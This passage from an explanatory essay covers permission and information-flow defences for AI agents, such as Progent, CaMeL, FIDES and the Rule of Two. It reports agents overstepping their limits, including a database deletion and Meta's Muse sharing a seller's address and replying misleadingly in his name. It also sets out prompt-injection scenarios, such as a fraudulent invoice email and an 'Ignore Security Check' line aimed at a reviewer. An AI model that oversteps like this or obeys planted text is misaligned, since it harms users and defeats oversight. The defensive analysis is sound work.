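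Huang thinks such failures happen because people authorise a whole task but the software checks individual operations, so the harm appears only in the combined result of many steps that each look acceptable. This may explain some slow failures, but it doesn't explain these three very well. A single request deleted the PocketOS data. Lemkin had ruled out any change to his database, and the first deletion already went against Yue's instructions. The software could have prevented the harm in all three cases by refusing one kind of operation.

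### A permission the user had granted

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. He had not prohibited the agent from doing anything. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig".

The screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show a listing at CA$15. Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman, sent him Robb's address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. He had brought his wife and daughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI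 Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays interviews by the Guardian. Muse then apologised in Robb's name, with the excuse that he had "got tied up".

Robb initially said he had never approved any of this. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, explains that he then went through the records with Meta's staff. During set-up, Muse had asked for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". The messages used a template containing the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings, and Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

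Press accounts differ on the price. Mint reports that Muse accepted $600, which is hard to reconcile with a CA$15 listing or with Robb's complaint about a lowball offer. Mint also mentions a price display error, which may explain the difference. Muse's explanation is no more reliable. Bot Mutiny quotes it as writing "I never asked for consent", but according to the records, it had asked Robb for permission to send messages, though not for approval of this sale.

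On Marketplace, sellers use messages to accept an offer, give out their address and tell a buyer that they are at home. When Robb permanently allowed Muse to send messages, he let it do all of these without checking with him. Muse needed far less permission to tell a buyer that the keyboard was still for sale.

Some users may not even have made that choice. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Reuters report, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't remember giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse could read notifications by default. Meta's spokesperson said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also found in their own tests that Muse could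 access Signal messages.

A user who discovers such a permission can withdraw it, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that users cannot take back data an agent has already seen. Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse said it would. Unless he also changed the "Allow Always" setting, he was relying on an instruction to the agent, as Lemkin and Yue had.

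## Limiting what an agent is able to do

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the rule of least privilege, which is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also thought a system should start with no access and add permissions one by one, instead of starting with full access and removing some. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both principles and observes that coding agents routinely reverse the second. Once installed, these agents can use the user's files, stored credentials and network connection.

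### Ambient authority and choosing a file

Security researchers say a program has ambient authority when it may use everything its user may use, whatever the program is for. A word processor needs only the letter you are writing, but on a traditional desktop computer it can also read your tax return and delete your photos. Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, remove this excess access. A program that uses capabilities can open a file only if someone has given it a reference to that file.

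Handing out references by hand would be tedious, but in the early 2000s the computer scientist Ka-Ping Yee pointed out that people already do something very similar when they double-click a document. The double-click shows the computer which file they want the program to use, and the system can treat that choice as permission to use that one file. This approach is called authority by designation. Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory built it into Polaris, a prototype for Windows XP that Yee worked on. Polaris ran a program under a separate account with almost no permissions. When the user opened a document, Polaris copied it to a place the account could reach, and later copied the changes back. A virus in the document could ruin it but could not reach the user's other files.

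Polaris never had to infer what the user intended or ask extra questions, because the user had to choose a file anyway.

Agents make this harder, since people use them to avoid making such choices. "Pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify any file, account or amount. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adapts capabilities to a coding agent by predicting what the task will need before the agent reads any project files or tool results, so text planted there cannot influence the prediction. The surrounding software then uses the prediction to set an upper limit on the agent's permissions. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's permissions must fall within the same limit. The method limits the damage much as Polaris did, but it depends on a guess about the user's intent.

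### A payee list and a spending cap

For a job that repeats every month, the firm can write the limits itself. Suppose the invoice assistant makes 40 payments a month from an account holding $200,000, and gets 0.5% of them wrong for one reason or another. These figures are invented. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year's 480 payments is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{480} \approx 0.91$$

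or 91%, with 2.4 errors expected. To bring the chance below 10%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one payment in roughly 4,500. A better model might manage that for honest mistakes. Fraud is less predictable, because attackers can reuse an email that works.

The firm can also limit the cost of each error. Without a limit, one wrong payment could empty the account of $200,000. If the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 from the assistant, a single error can lose at most $5,000, and a year's errors cost at most $12,000 on average. The chance of at least one error in a year is still 91%, and the firm also needs a limit on total payments, as it would with a clerk.

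An approved-payee list works differently. Someone at the firm checks each supplier's account number once, and the bank refuses payments to any other account. Suppose the timber bill is $4,200 and the cleaners charge $600:

| Rule | Timber payment to the fraudster | Second payment to the cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 cap on each payment | Goes through | Goes through |
| Approved-payee list | Stopped | Goes through |
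| One payment per invoice number | Goes through | Stopped |

The cap stops neither payment at these amounts, though it would stop a fraudulent bill for $60,000. The payee list stops the fraud only if it contains account numbers, because the fraudster's email uses the real supplier's name. The assistant also must not be able to edit the list, or it could add the new account while trying to help pay the bill.

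The firm's bank may be unable to enforce such rules. Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service without the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that an OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a type of operation, such as making payments, without specifying the payee or the amount.

The software that developers use to build agents often doesn't limit what an agent can do with a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit by Mellafe Zuvic, covers LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. By default, all three control which tools an agent has (the "capability" in the title), but common defaults treat having a tool as permission to make any call to it. A firm that wants to restrict payments to a list of approved payees may therefore have to add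 its own check between the assistant and the bank.

### A new policy for each request

A fixed list of permitted actions suits an assistant with one job, but it suits a general assistant badly. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of sending money, which is appropriate when the user has asked the assistant to pay refunds but is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed list cannot allow the refunds without also allowing the theft.

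*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that permissions are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. For an agent, the user's request may be the only guide. If a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. Nobody could write that policy before the user made the request.

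Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a prototype that writes a policy when the request arrives. In their example, Alice asks an agent to find her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. A separate model receives her request, the tools' documentation and some facts that the developer trusts, such as usernames and email addresses. It does not see the emails. It produces a rule for each tool, including these two:

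| Tool | Permitted | Conditions | Reason supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent" | Alice needs to answer urgent messages |
| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletions |

A model writes the policy, but ordinary code enforces it. Before the agent runs a command, the code compares the command and its inputs with the policy. The wording of an email can't change the result. If they don't match, the code blocks the command and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

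Policies in Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, work in much the same way. For the invoice assistant, one might contain these two rules:

```
allow read_email
allow pay when account in approved_accounts and amount <= 5000
```

The code blocks any call that matches neither line, so the assistant could not delete an email or share a file.

Progent also lets a policy change during the task, which gives attackers an opening. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list says to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, which requires more tools. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would also require more tools. So the legitimate request for wider permission and the malicious one both come from text in an email.

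Progent doesn't rely on a model to tell them apart. A model proposes a new policy, $P'$, and a solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares it with the old one, $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that would expand an agent's permissions needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. In one of their tests, 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

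### Using the permissions that services already offer

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of OAuth scopes that will do the job, rather than writing new rules. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make. Choosing the scopes is difficult because several can permit the same call, as is the case for 24 of the 37 calls available in Google Calendar.

Let $x_v$ be 1 if the system grants scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{cost}(v)$ be the number of different calls that scope $v$ permits. MiniScope's solver minimises

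$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

on condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first and permits three kinds of call in total, another covers the second and permits four, and a third covers both and permits five. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would cost 7, whereas the third scope alone costs 5.

The user then refuses the scopes or approves them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope holds the real credentials and checks each call against the approved scopes before passing it on. If an email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the solver will find the smallest scope that permits deletion, and the user has to notice that something is wrong.

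Counting calls is a crude measure of danger. A scope that permits ten ways of reading a calendar counts as more dangerous than one that only permits deleting it. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute other measures. There may also be no single smallest permission. One scope might let an agent read all your mail, and another might let it read and edit a single folder, so neither is strictly smaller. Someone still has to decide whether privacy or protection from changes matters more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique.

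*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that reduces the number of rules by labelling the tools. The labels cover such things as whether a tool reads or writes, how much harm it could do and whether its output is trustworthy. A rule can then apply to every tool with certain labels. One rule prohibits sensitive changes after the agent has used a tool that brings in unfiltered text from outside (the next section covers tracking where data comes from). That rule would probably stop the invoice assistant from paying anyone, because the assistant has to read suppliers' emails first.

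Depending on its rules, SEAgent can block a call, permit it or ask the user. If no rule applies, the call goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access unless a rule permits it. The difference matters when the developer has failed to foresee a danger.

### How the four systems did in tests

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and on a similar benchmark called ASB. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of the users' tasks as they did without it.

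Those figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement, because the researchers imitated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permission, so the solver's check never prevented anything. The improvement must have come mostly from the policies themselves, so GPT-4o was rarely fooled when writing them. Policies based only on the user's request, with no later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though this reviewer was probably more attentive than a busy office manager would be.

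Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or a second benchmark, InjecAgent, and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without SEAgent. But the researchers wrote their policies for the kinds of attack they had identified, so the result doesn't show how well SEAgent would stop a kind they had missed.

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran a much smaller test of Conseca, with 20 computer tasks such as backing up important files by email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none under one that prohibited all changes. The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail.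 Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. With a request like that, the policy can't distinguish a colleague's instruction from an attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues gave five models an agent's plan and a list of permission scopes, and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The researchers used the solver's answers as the standard. The three proprietary models matched those answers 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models 20% to 34%. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more calls than necessary on average, while Qwen3-30B's permitted more than twice as many as necessary.

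The December 2025 study also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permission than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed only reading functions, but its permissions allowed 50 kinds of call, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. The companies may have changed these permissions since then.

None of the four studies counted accidents that happened without an attacker. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents don't overstep unless someone prompts them to, but the PocketOS deletion and the results from ToolPrivBench contradict this. A system that blocks every call not on its list should still stop many such accidents, because it blocks those calls whatever the agent's reasons. The closest evidence comes from *SkillScope* (2026), which studied skills, the packages of instructions and code that users add to agents. Of 68,312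 skills, 6,590 contained actions beyond what the user's task required. With restrictions tailored to the task, about 89% fewer of these actions ran.

### Who decides what the task needs

Someone has to turn a vague request into exact permissions. If a model does this, the system still depends on a model's judgement, but now about the policy. *Sapien* acknowledges that using one model to restrict another may seem circular, but argues that the policy writer is much less exposed to whatever misleads the agent. This is an advantage when the policy writer sees only the user's request. The policy writer also decides before anything has gone wrong, and a person can inspect the policy.

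The drawback is that the policy writer may not know enough to write a suitable policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy writer needs to read the email to know which actions to permit, but reading it exposes the policy writer to the same tricks as the agent.

Models also make errors when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* gives models 120 computing tasks and asks which files an agent should be able to read, write or run for each. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions the work required and granted others that were sensitive or unnecessary. Telling a model to be stricter wouldn't fix both kinds of error, because it would presumably then leave out even more of the permissions the work requires.

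Alice's policy contains errors of both kinds. The condition on the recipient only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so it would also accept an outside address where the attacker's domain follows those characters. According to the reason supplied with the rule, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the condition doesn't check this. The rule is also too strict, because Alice's agent couldn't reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down". Conseca's designers rely on experts to check that the reasons match the conditions, but few office managers would notice a missing character in a search pattern.

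Progent's policy updates could also help the fraudster behind the timber email. Suppose the first policy permits payments to any account, since the manager's request doesn't name one. After reading the email, the policy writer proposes restricting the timber payment to the account number in the email. The new policy permits fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval, and the assistant can now pay the timber bill only to the fraudster's account. If the first policy had permitted no payments, the change would have needed approval, but so would paying every other invoice.

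*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside review, warned that hostile text might lead Progent to relax its rules during an update. Requiring approval for wider permissions addresses that risk if the approver is careful, but it doesn't address an update that restricts the agent to the wrong account.

Progent also lets an organisation write fixed rules that the code applies first and that no policy for a single task can override. If one of these rules blocks payments to any account outside an approved list, and a person has checked the account numbers on that list, the fraud fails whatever the policy writer proposes.

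Developers can also prepare policies in advance for different kinds of request, as in *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025). This gives them time to test the rules, but they have to foresee what users will want. Preparing policies in advance is probably the better choice for a firm whose assistant does the same few jobs every month.

### Work that resists narrow limits

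An agent that writes code is much harder to confine than one that pays invoices. To fix a failing test, it may need to read any file in the project, and it often can't tell in advance which files it will have to change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) calls this a dilemma, because a useful agent needs authority that can change as it works.

Even so, some permissions are plainly unnecessary. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent assigned to fix a test shouldn't get write access to the pipeline, the automated process that builds and releases the software. The paper also recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. Noyan explains in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. The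 agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file, so the company would also have had to limit which files the agent could read.

How precise a policy can be depends on the tools it controls. A rule about a payment tool can specify an account and an amount. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command, and a rule that allows this tool without further limits allows nearly everything. Browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, which are just as hard to write rules about. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website, which can show that a click is about to post a comment or delete a page. But someone who knows the site has to explain what its messages mean.

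### Permitted actions that are still wrong

The second payment to the cleaners is within the cap, goes to a payee on the list, and serves the manager's request. The four systems could block it only if someone had written a rule about earlier payments. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, if a user has authorised a shopping agent to buy either of two products, an attacker might persuade the agent to prefer one of them.

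MiniScope has the same weakness within each scope. It probably wouldn't have helped Robb, because permission to message buyers also allows sending them an address. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a finer version could restrict messages to one recipient, but Muse sent the address to a genuine buyer. A rule would have needed to distinguish answering questions from accepting an offer, and an agent does both in ordinary text.

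*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also apply to the data that tools return. An invoice assistant might receive only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from each bill. Such limits could reduce leaks, but the assistant would still receive a false account number if the bill contained one.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that an agent should work out which steps would help the user without inventing new authority for itself, and admit that this is hard when the request is ambiguous. Limits on permissions enforce the rule against inventing authority, but they don't help an agent choose correctly among the steps it is allowed to take.

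### Fast, smart and secure

Schneier and Raghavan suspect that this is a permanent trade-off. They write that people want agents to be fast, smart and secure, "but you can only get two". For a drive-through they would choose fast and secure, training the agent narrowly on the language of food orders and having it refer everything else to a manager.

They offer the trilemma as a probable limit and don't try to prove it. The tests above suggest that the drawbacks vary. MiniScope's solver and checks added only 1% to 6% to the running time, excluding the time users spent on approvals. With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20. In Progent, 6% of policy changes need approval, which takes time if a person reviews them. An agent can therefore have a good deal of all three qualities on many tasks, but none of these systems could guarantee security on an open-ended request without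 asking a person or refusing part of the work.

The case for limiting an agent's permissions is stronger than the case for narrowing its training. An agent trained only on food orders could still accept an order for 18,000 cups of water, because that is a food order, but a limit on quantity would block it. An agent with no control over the cash drawer can't open it, however broad its training.

The invoice assistant could work this way. Suppose two of its 40 payments each month involve a new supplier or a changed account number. The assistant would pay the other 38 and refer those two to the manager, who would have 24 cases a year to check, including the timber email. The assistant could no longer pay a new supplier on the day the bill arrived, but a small firm could probably tolerate that.

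A firm that gives each job to a different narrow agent should also check what the agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents may combine. For example, one agent might be able to read the payroll but not send anything, while another can email anyone but can't read the payroll. If the first can pass text to the second, the second can still email the salary data outside the firm.

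## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Suppose the firm also lets its assistant answer suppliers' questions by email, and the mail server rejects messages to addresses that aren't on the supplier list. The timber supplier writes to ask what its rivals are charging. The assistant is allowed to read the rivals' quotes and to email this supplier, so its permissions don't stop it from attaching the quotes to its reply.

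The problem here is that an outsider's text determined what the assistant sent. Several designs restrict what outside text can change, whether or not anyone has recognised it as hostile.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

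1. The privileged model requests the latest email and gives it a name, `VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores the text under that name, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as `VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

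If the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's messages, the quarantined model may follow it but has no tool for deleting anything, and the privileged model, which has the tool, never receives the instruction. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", and the controller has checked that it does.

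Displaying the summary can be dangerous too. If it contains an image hosted on an attacker's website, the user's computer will request that image, and the web address in the request can contain private data. Willison would therefore block links and images unless they point to approved sites. Even then, an attacker could use the summary to persuade the user to copy a block of coded text into a website. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

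### What CaMeL adds

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's design. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the address and send the document there, and the quarantined model looks for the address in the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The plan then runs unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker.

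Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Software called an interpreter runs the program step by step and tracks which values it derived from which others. Each value carries labels for its source and who may read it. (The paper calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities they don't grant access to anything.) Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the inputs with a policy. An email policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address is trusted, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user.

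For "Pay this month's invoices", the privileged model might write this program before either model has seen an email:

```
for email in find_emails("invoices", "this month"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("supplier, amount, account", email)
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

When the program reaches the timber email, the interpreter labels the text as coming from outside the firm. The quarantined model extracts the false account number, and the number inherits the label. If the policy permits payments only to account numbers that came from the manager or the firm's own records, the interpreter stops the payment and asks the manager.

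That policy would also stop the legitimate payments, because their account numbers come from emails too. A better program would take only the supplier's name and the amount from the email, and look up the account number in the firm's records. The timber money would then go to the real supplier, even though no part of the system had noticed the fraud. If the supplier really had changed banks, the payment would go to the old account and someone at the firm would have to sort it out.

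For this payment, CaMeL does little more than the approved-payee list in the last section. It helps more when an email tries to add a step. If the timber email also told the assistant to forward the firm's bank statements, the assistant wouldn't do it, because the program has no line that forwards anything. Setting the plan before the assistant reads the email also avoids the weakness in Progent, where a policy written after reading the email could allow the timber payment to go only to the fraudster's account.

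Willison likes CaMeL because it doesn't depend on another model to detect attacks. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, since attackers will look for the 1% it misses. CaMeL may also improve privacy, because the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own computer, so the company that runs the privileged model never receives the emails. But Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may stop reading approval requests if they get too many.

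### Labels for trust and secrecy

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and engineers used it in phones and web browsers before anyone applied it to agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

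In the firm, the manager ($M$), the bookkeeper ($B$) and the timber supplier ($T$) may read the timber supplier's quote. The manager, the bookkeeper and a rival supplier ($R$) may read the rival's. The permitted readers of a comparison of the two quotes are therefore

$$\{M, B, T\} \cap \{M, B, R\} = \{M, B\}$$

The assistant may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. It therefore can't send the rival's quote to the timber supplier, however the supplier words the request. A separate rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if they depend solely on trusted data.

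Like SEAgent's rule against sensitive changes, this rule would stop an ordinary agent from paying anyone after it reads an outside email, because everything in its context window would then count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the untrusted parts of a tool's result in named variables, much as Willison's design does, and shows the model only the rest. The decision to call a tool can then remain trusted even if one of the tool's inputs is untrusted. For example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

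Sometimes the model needs information from a stored email. It can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no on whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker might be able to change a no to a yes but can't fit an instruction into the answer, so a policy may allow actions based on it.

Restricting the quarantined model's answers would also help with the supplier records. Under strict tracking, the timber supplier's account number would count as partly untrusted, because an email determined which record the program looked up. If the model can only choose a name from the firm's own list, a policy could reasonably allow this influence. The fraudster might still get the assistant to pay the wrong supplier, but couldn't get it to pay anyone outside the list.

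FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into a tool call, but it doesn't stop people from inferring private information from which calls the agent makes. If the agent asks suppliers for more time to pay only when the bank balance is low, the suppliers can guess that the balance is low even though the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against it would prohibit almost every visible action after the agent had read something private.

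### What the labels cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent and SEAgent, has 97 ordinary user tasks and a separate set of attacker's tasks in four settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. The testers check both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

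Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o, using the attack that had worked best against that model. The task scores below are averages over the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers, after checking by hand, did not consider real successes:

| Agent | Successful attacks | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
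| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped every attack, but FIDES completed only half the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies.

Some of the failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored values. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completing 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors, but a better model wouldn't help with the tasks that the policies are meant to block. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, and many require it to open a file and follow the instructions there. Opening the file makes the agent's context untrusted, and the policy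 then blocks it from scheduling a payment.

The count of zero successful attacks also depended on knowing where the attacks would appear. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. A firm has to label its data without that knowledge. The count also excludes attacks that altered only text, such as a false total in a summary, which could still mislead the office manager.

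Hiding untrusted text can lead an agent to make decisions without relevant information. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent saw only details like dates and amounts, decided that a large transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without knowing what the payment was for. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the agent broke no policy. In real use, the same agent might treat an ordinary large payment as suspicious.

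Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. The FIDES results are a reason to be careful with such claims, because a system can stop every attack in the benchmark and still be unable to do much of what people want.

### A reviewer that doesn't read the emails

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by letting the agent read everything and choose its own steps. A second model reviews each tool call before it runs. The reviewer receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls, but not the original text of emails or web pages. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the inputs match what the user specified. If the call fails a check, the reviewer returns the reason, and the agent can revise the call once.

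With GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer, the most effective of seven attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.69% of the time, down from 45.14% without a defence. When nobody attacked, the agent completed 85% of tasks with or without the reviewer, but the reviews made these tasks take about 1.4 times as long. The two studies measured performance somewhat differently, but AgentVisor clearly reduced useful work much less than FIDES did.

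In return, it loses the guarantee, because a model decides whether each call is acceptable. The test was also fairly easy and says little about the reviewer, since the other six attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. All seven were written by hand, and Ying and colleagues did not test computer-optimised attacks. They did try attacks aimed at the reviewer, with instructions such as "Ignore Security Check", and these failed. An attacker may still be able to reach the reviewer indirectly, because the reviewer reads the inputs that the agent proposes, and a fooled agent may copy the attacker's words into them.

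The reviewer would probably approve the payment requested in the timber email. The manager asked the assistant to pay invoices, so a payment serves her goal, and her request contains no account number for the reviewer to compare. The reviewer doesn't see the email, so it would miss the supplier's announcement of a new bank, which might have made it suspicious.

### Six patterns and what they give up

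Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents that deliberately can't do everything. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that work towards this:

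| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Using one result to decide the next step | Trick the user into requesting the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Changing the plan because of what it reads | Change the content of a planned email |
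| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the agent combines the answers | Detailed answers, and comparing the documents as it reads | Get a document counted when it shouldn't be |
| Dual model | A quarantined model reads outside text for a privileged one | Letting the model that plans read the text | Corrupt a value that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can program before reading the data | Corrupt a value, if the policy allows its use |
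| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the prompt that would have improved the reply | Plant text in the data that remains |

The last pattern is mainly for cases where the user is the attacker. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The system then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

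Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions in a malicious file could lead the agent to send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself counted as one. As they point out, an attacker could do the same by supplying an actual invoice. The prompt injection then amounts to ordinary invoice fraud, which the accounts department still has to catch.

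### The Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to label every value can use a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check on its actions. Meta intended the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The three properties resemble the combination Willison found in products similar to Copilot, but Meta's third property is broader, because an agent can do harm by changing something without sending data anywhere.

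The invoice assistant has all three. The firm could let it read emails only from known suppliers, though an attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. The firm could instead remove the assistant's access to the real bank account, but then the assistant couldn't pay anyone. The most practical option is probably to let the assistant prepare payments for the manager to approve.

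Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion involves no hostile text, so an agent restricted to trusted inputs would have satisfied the rule and could still have deleted the database.

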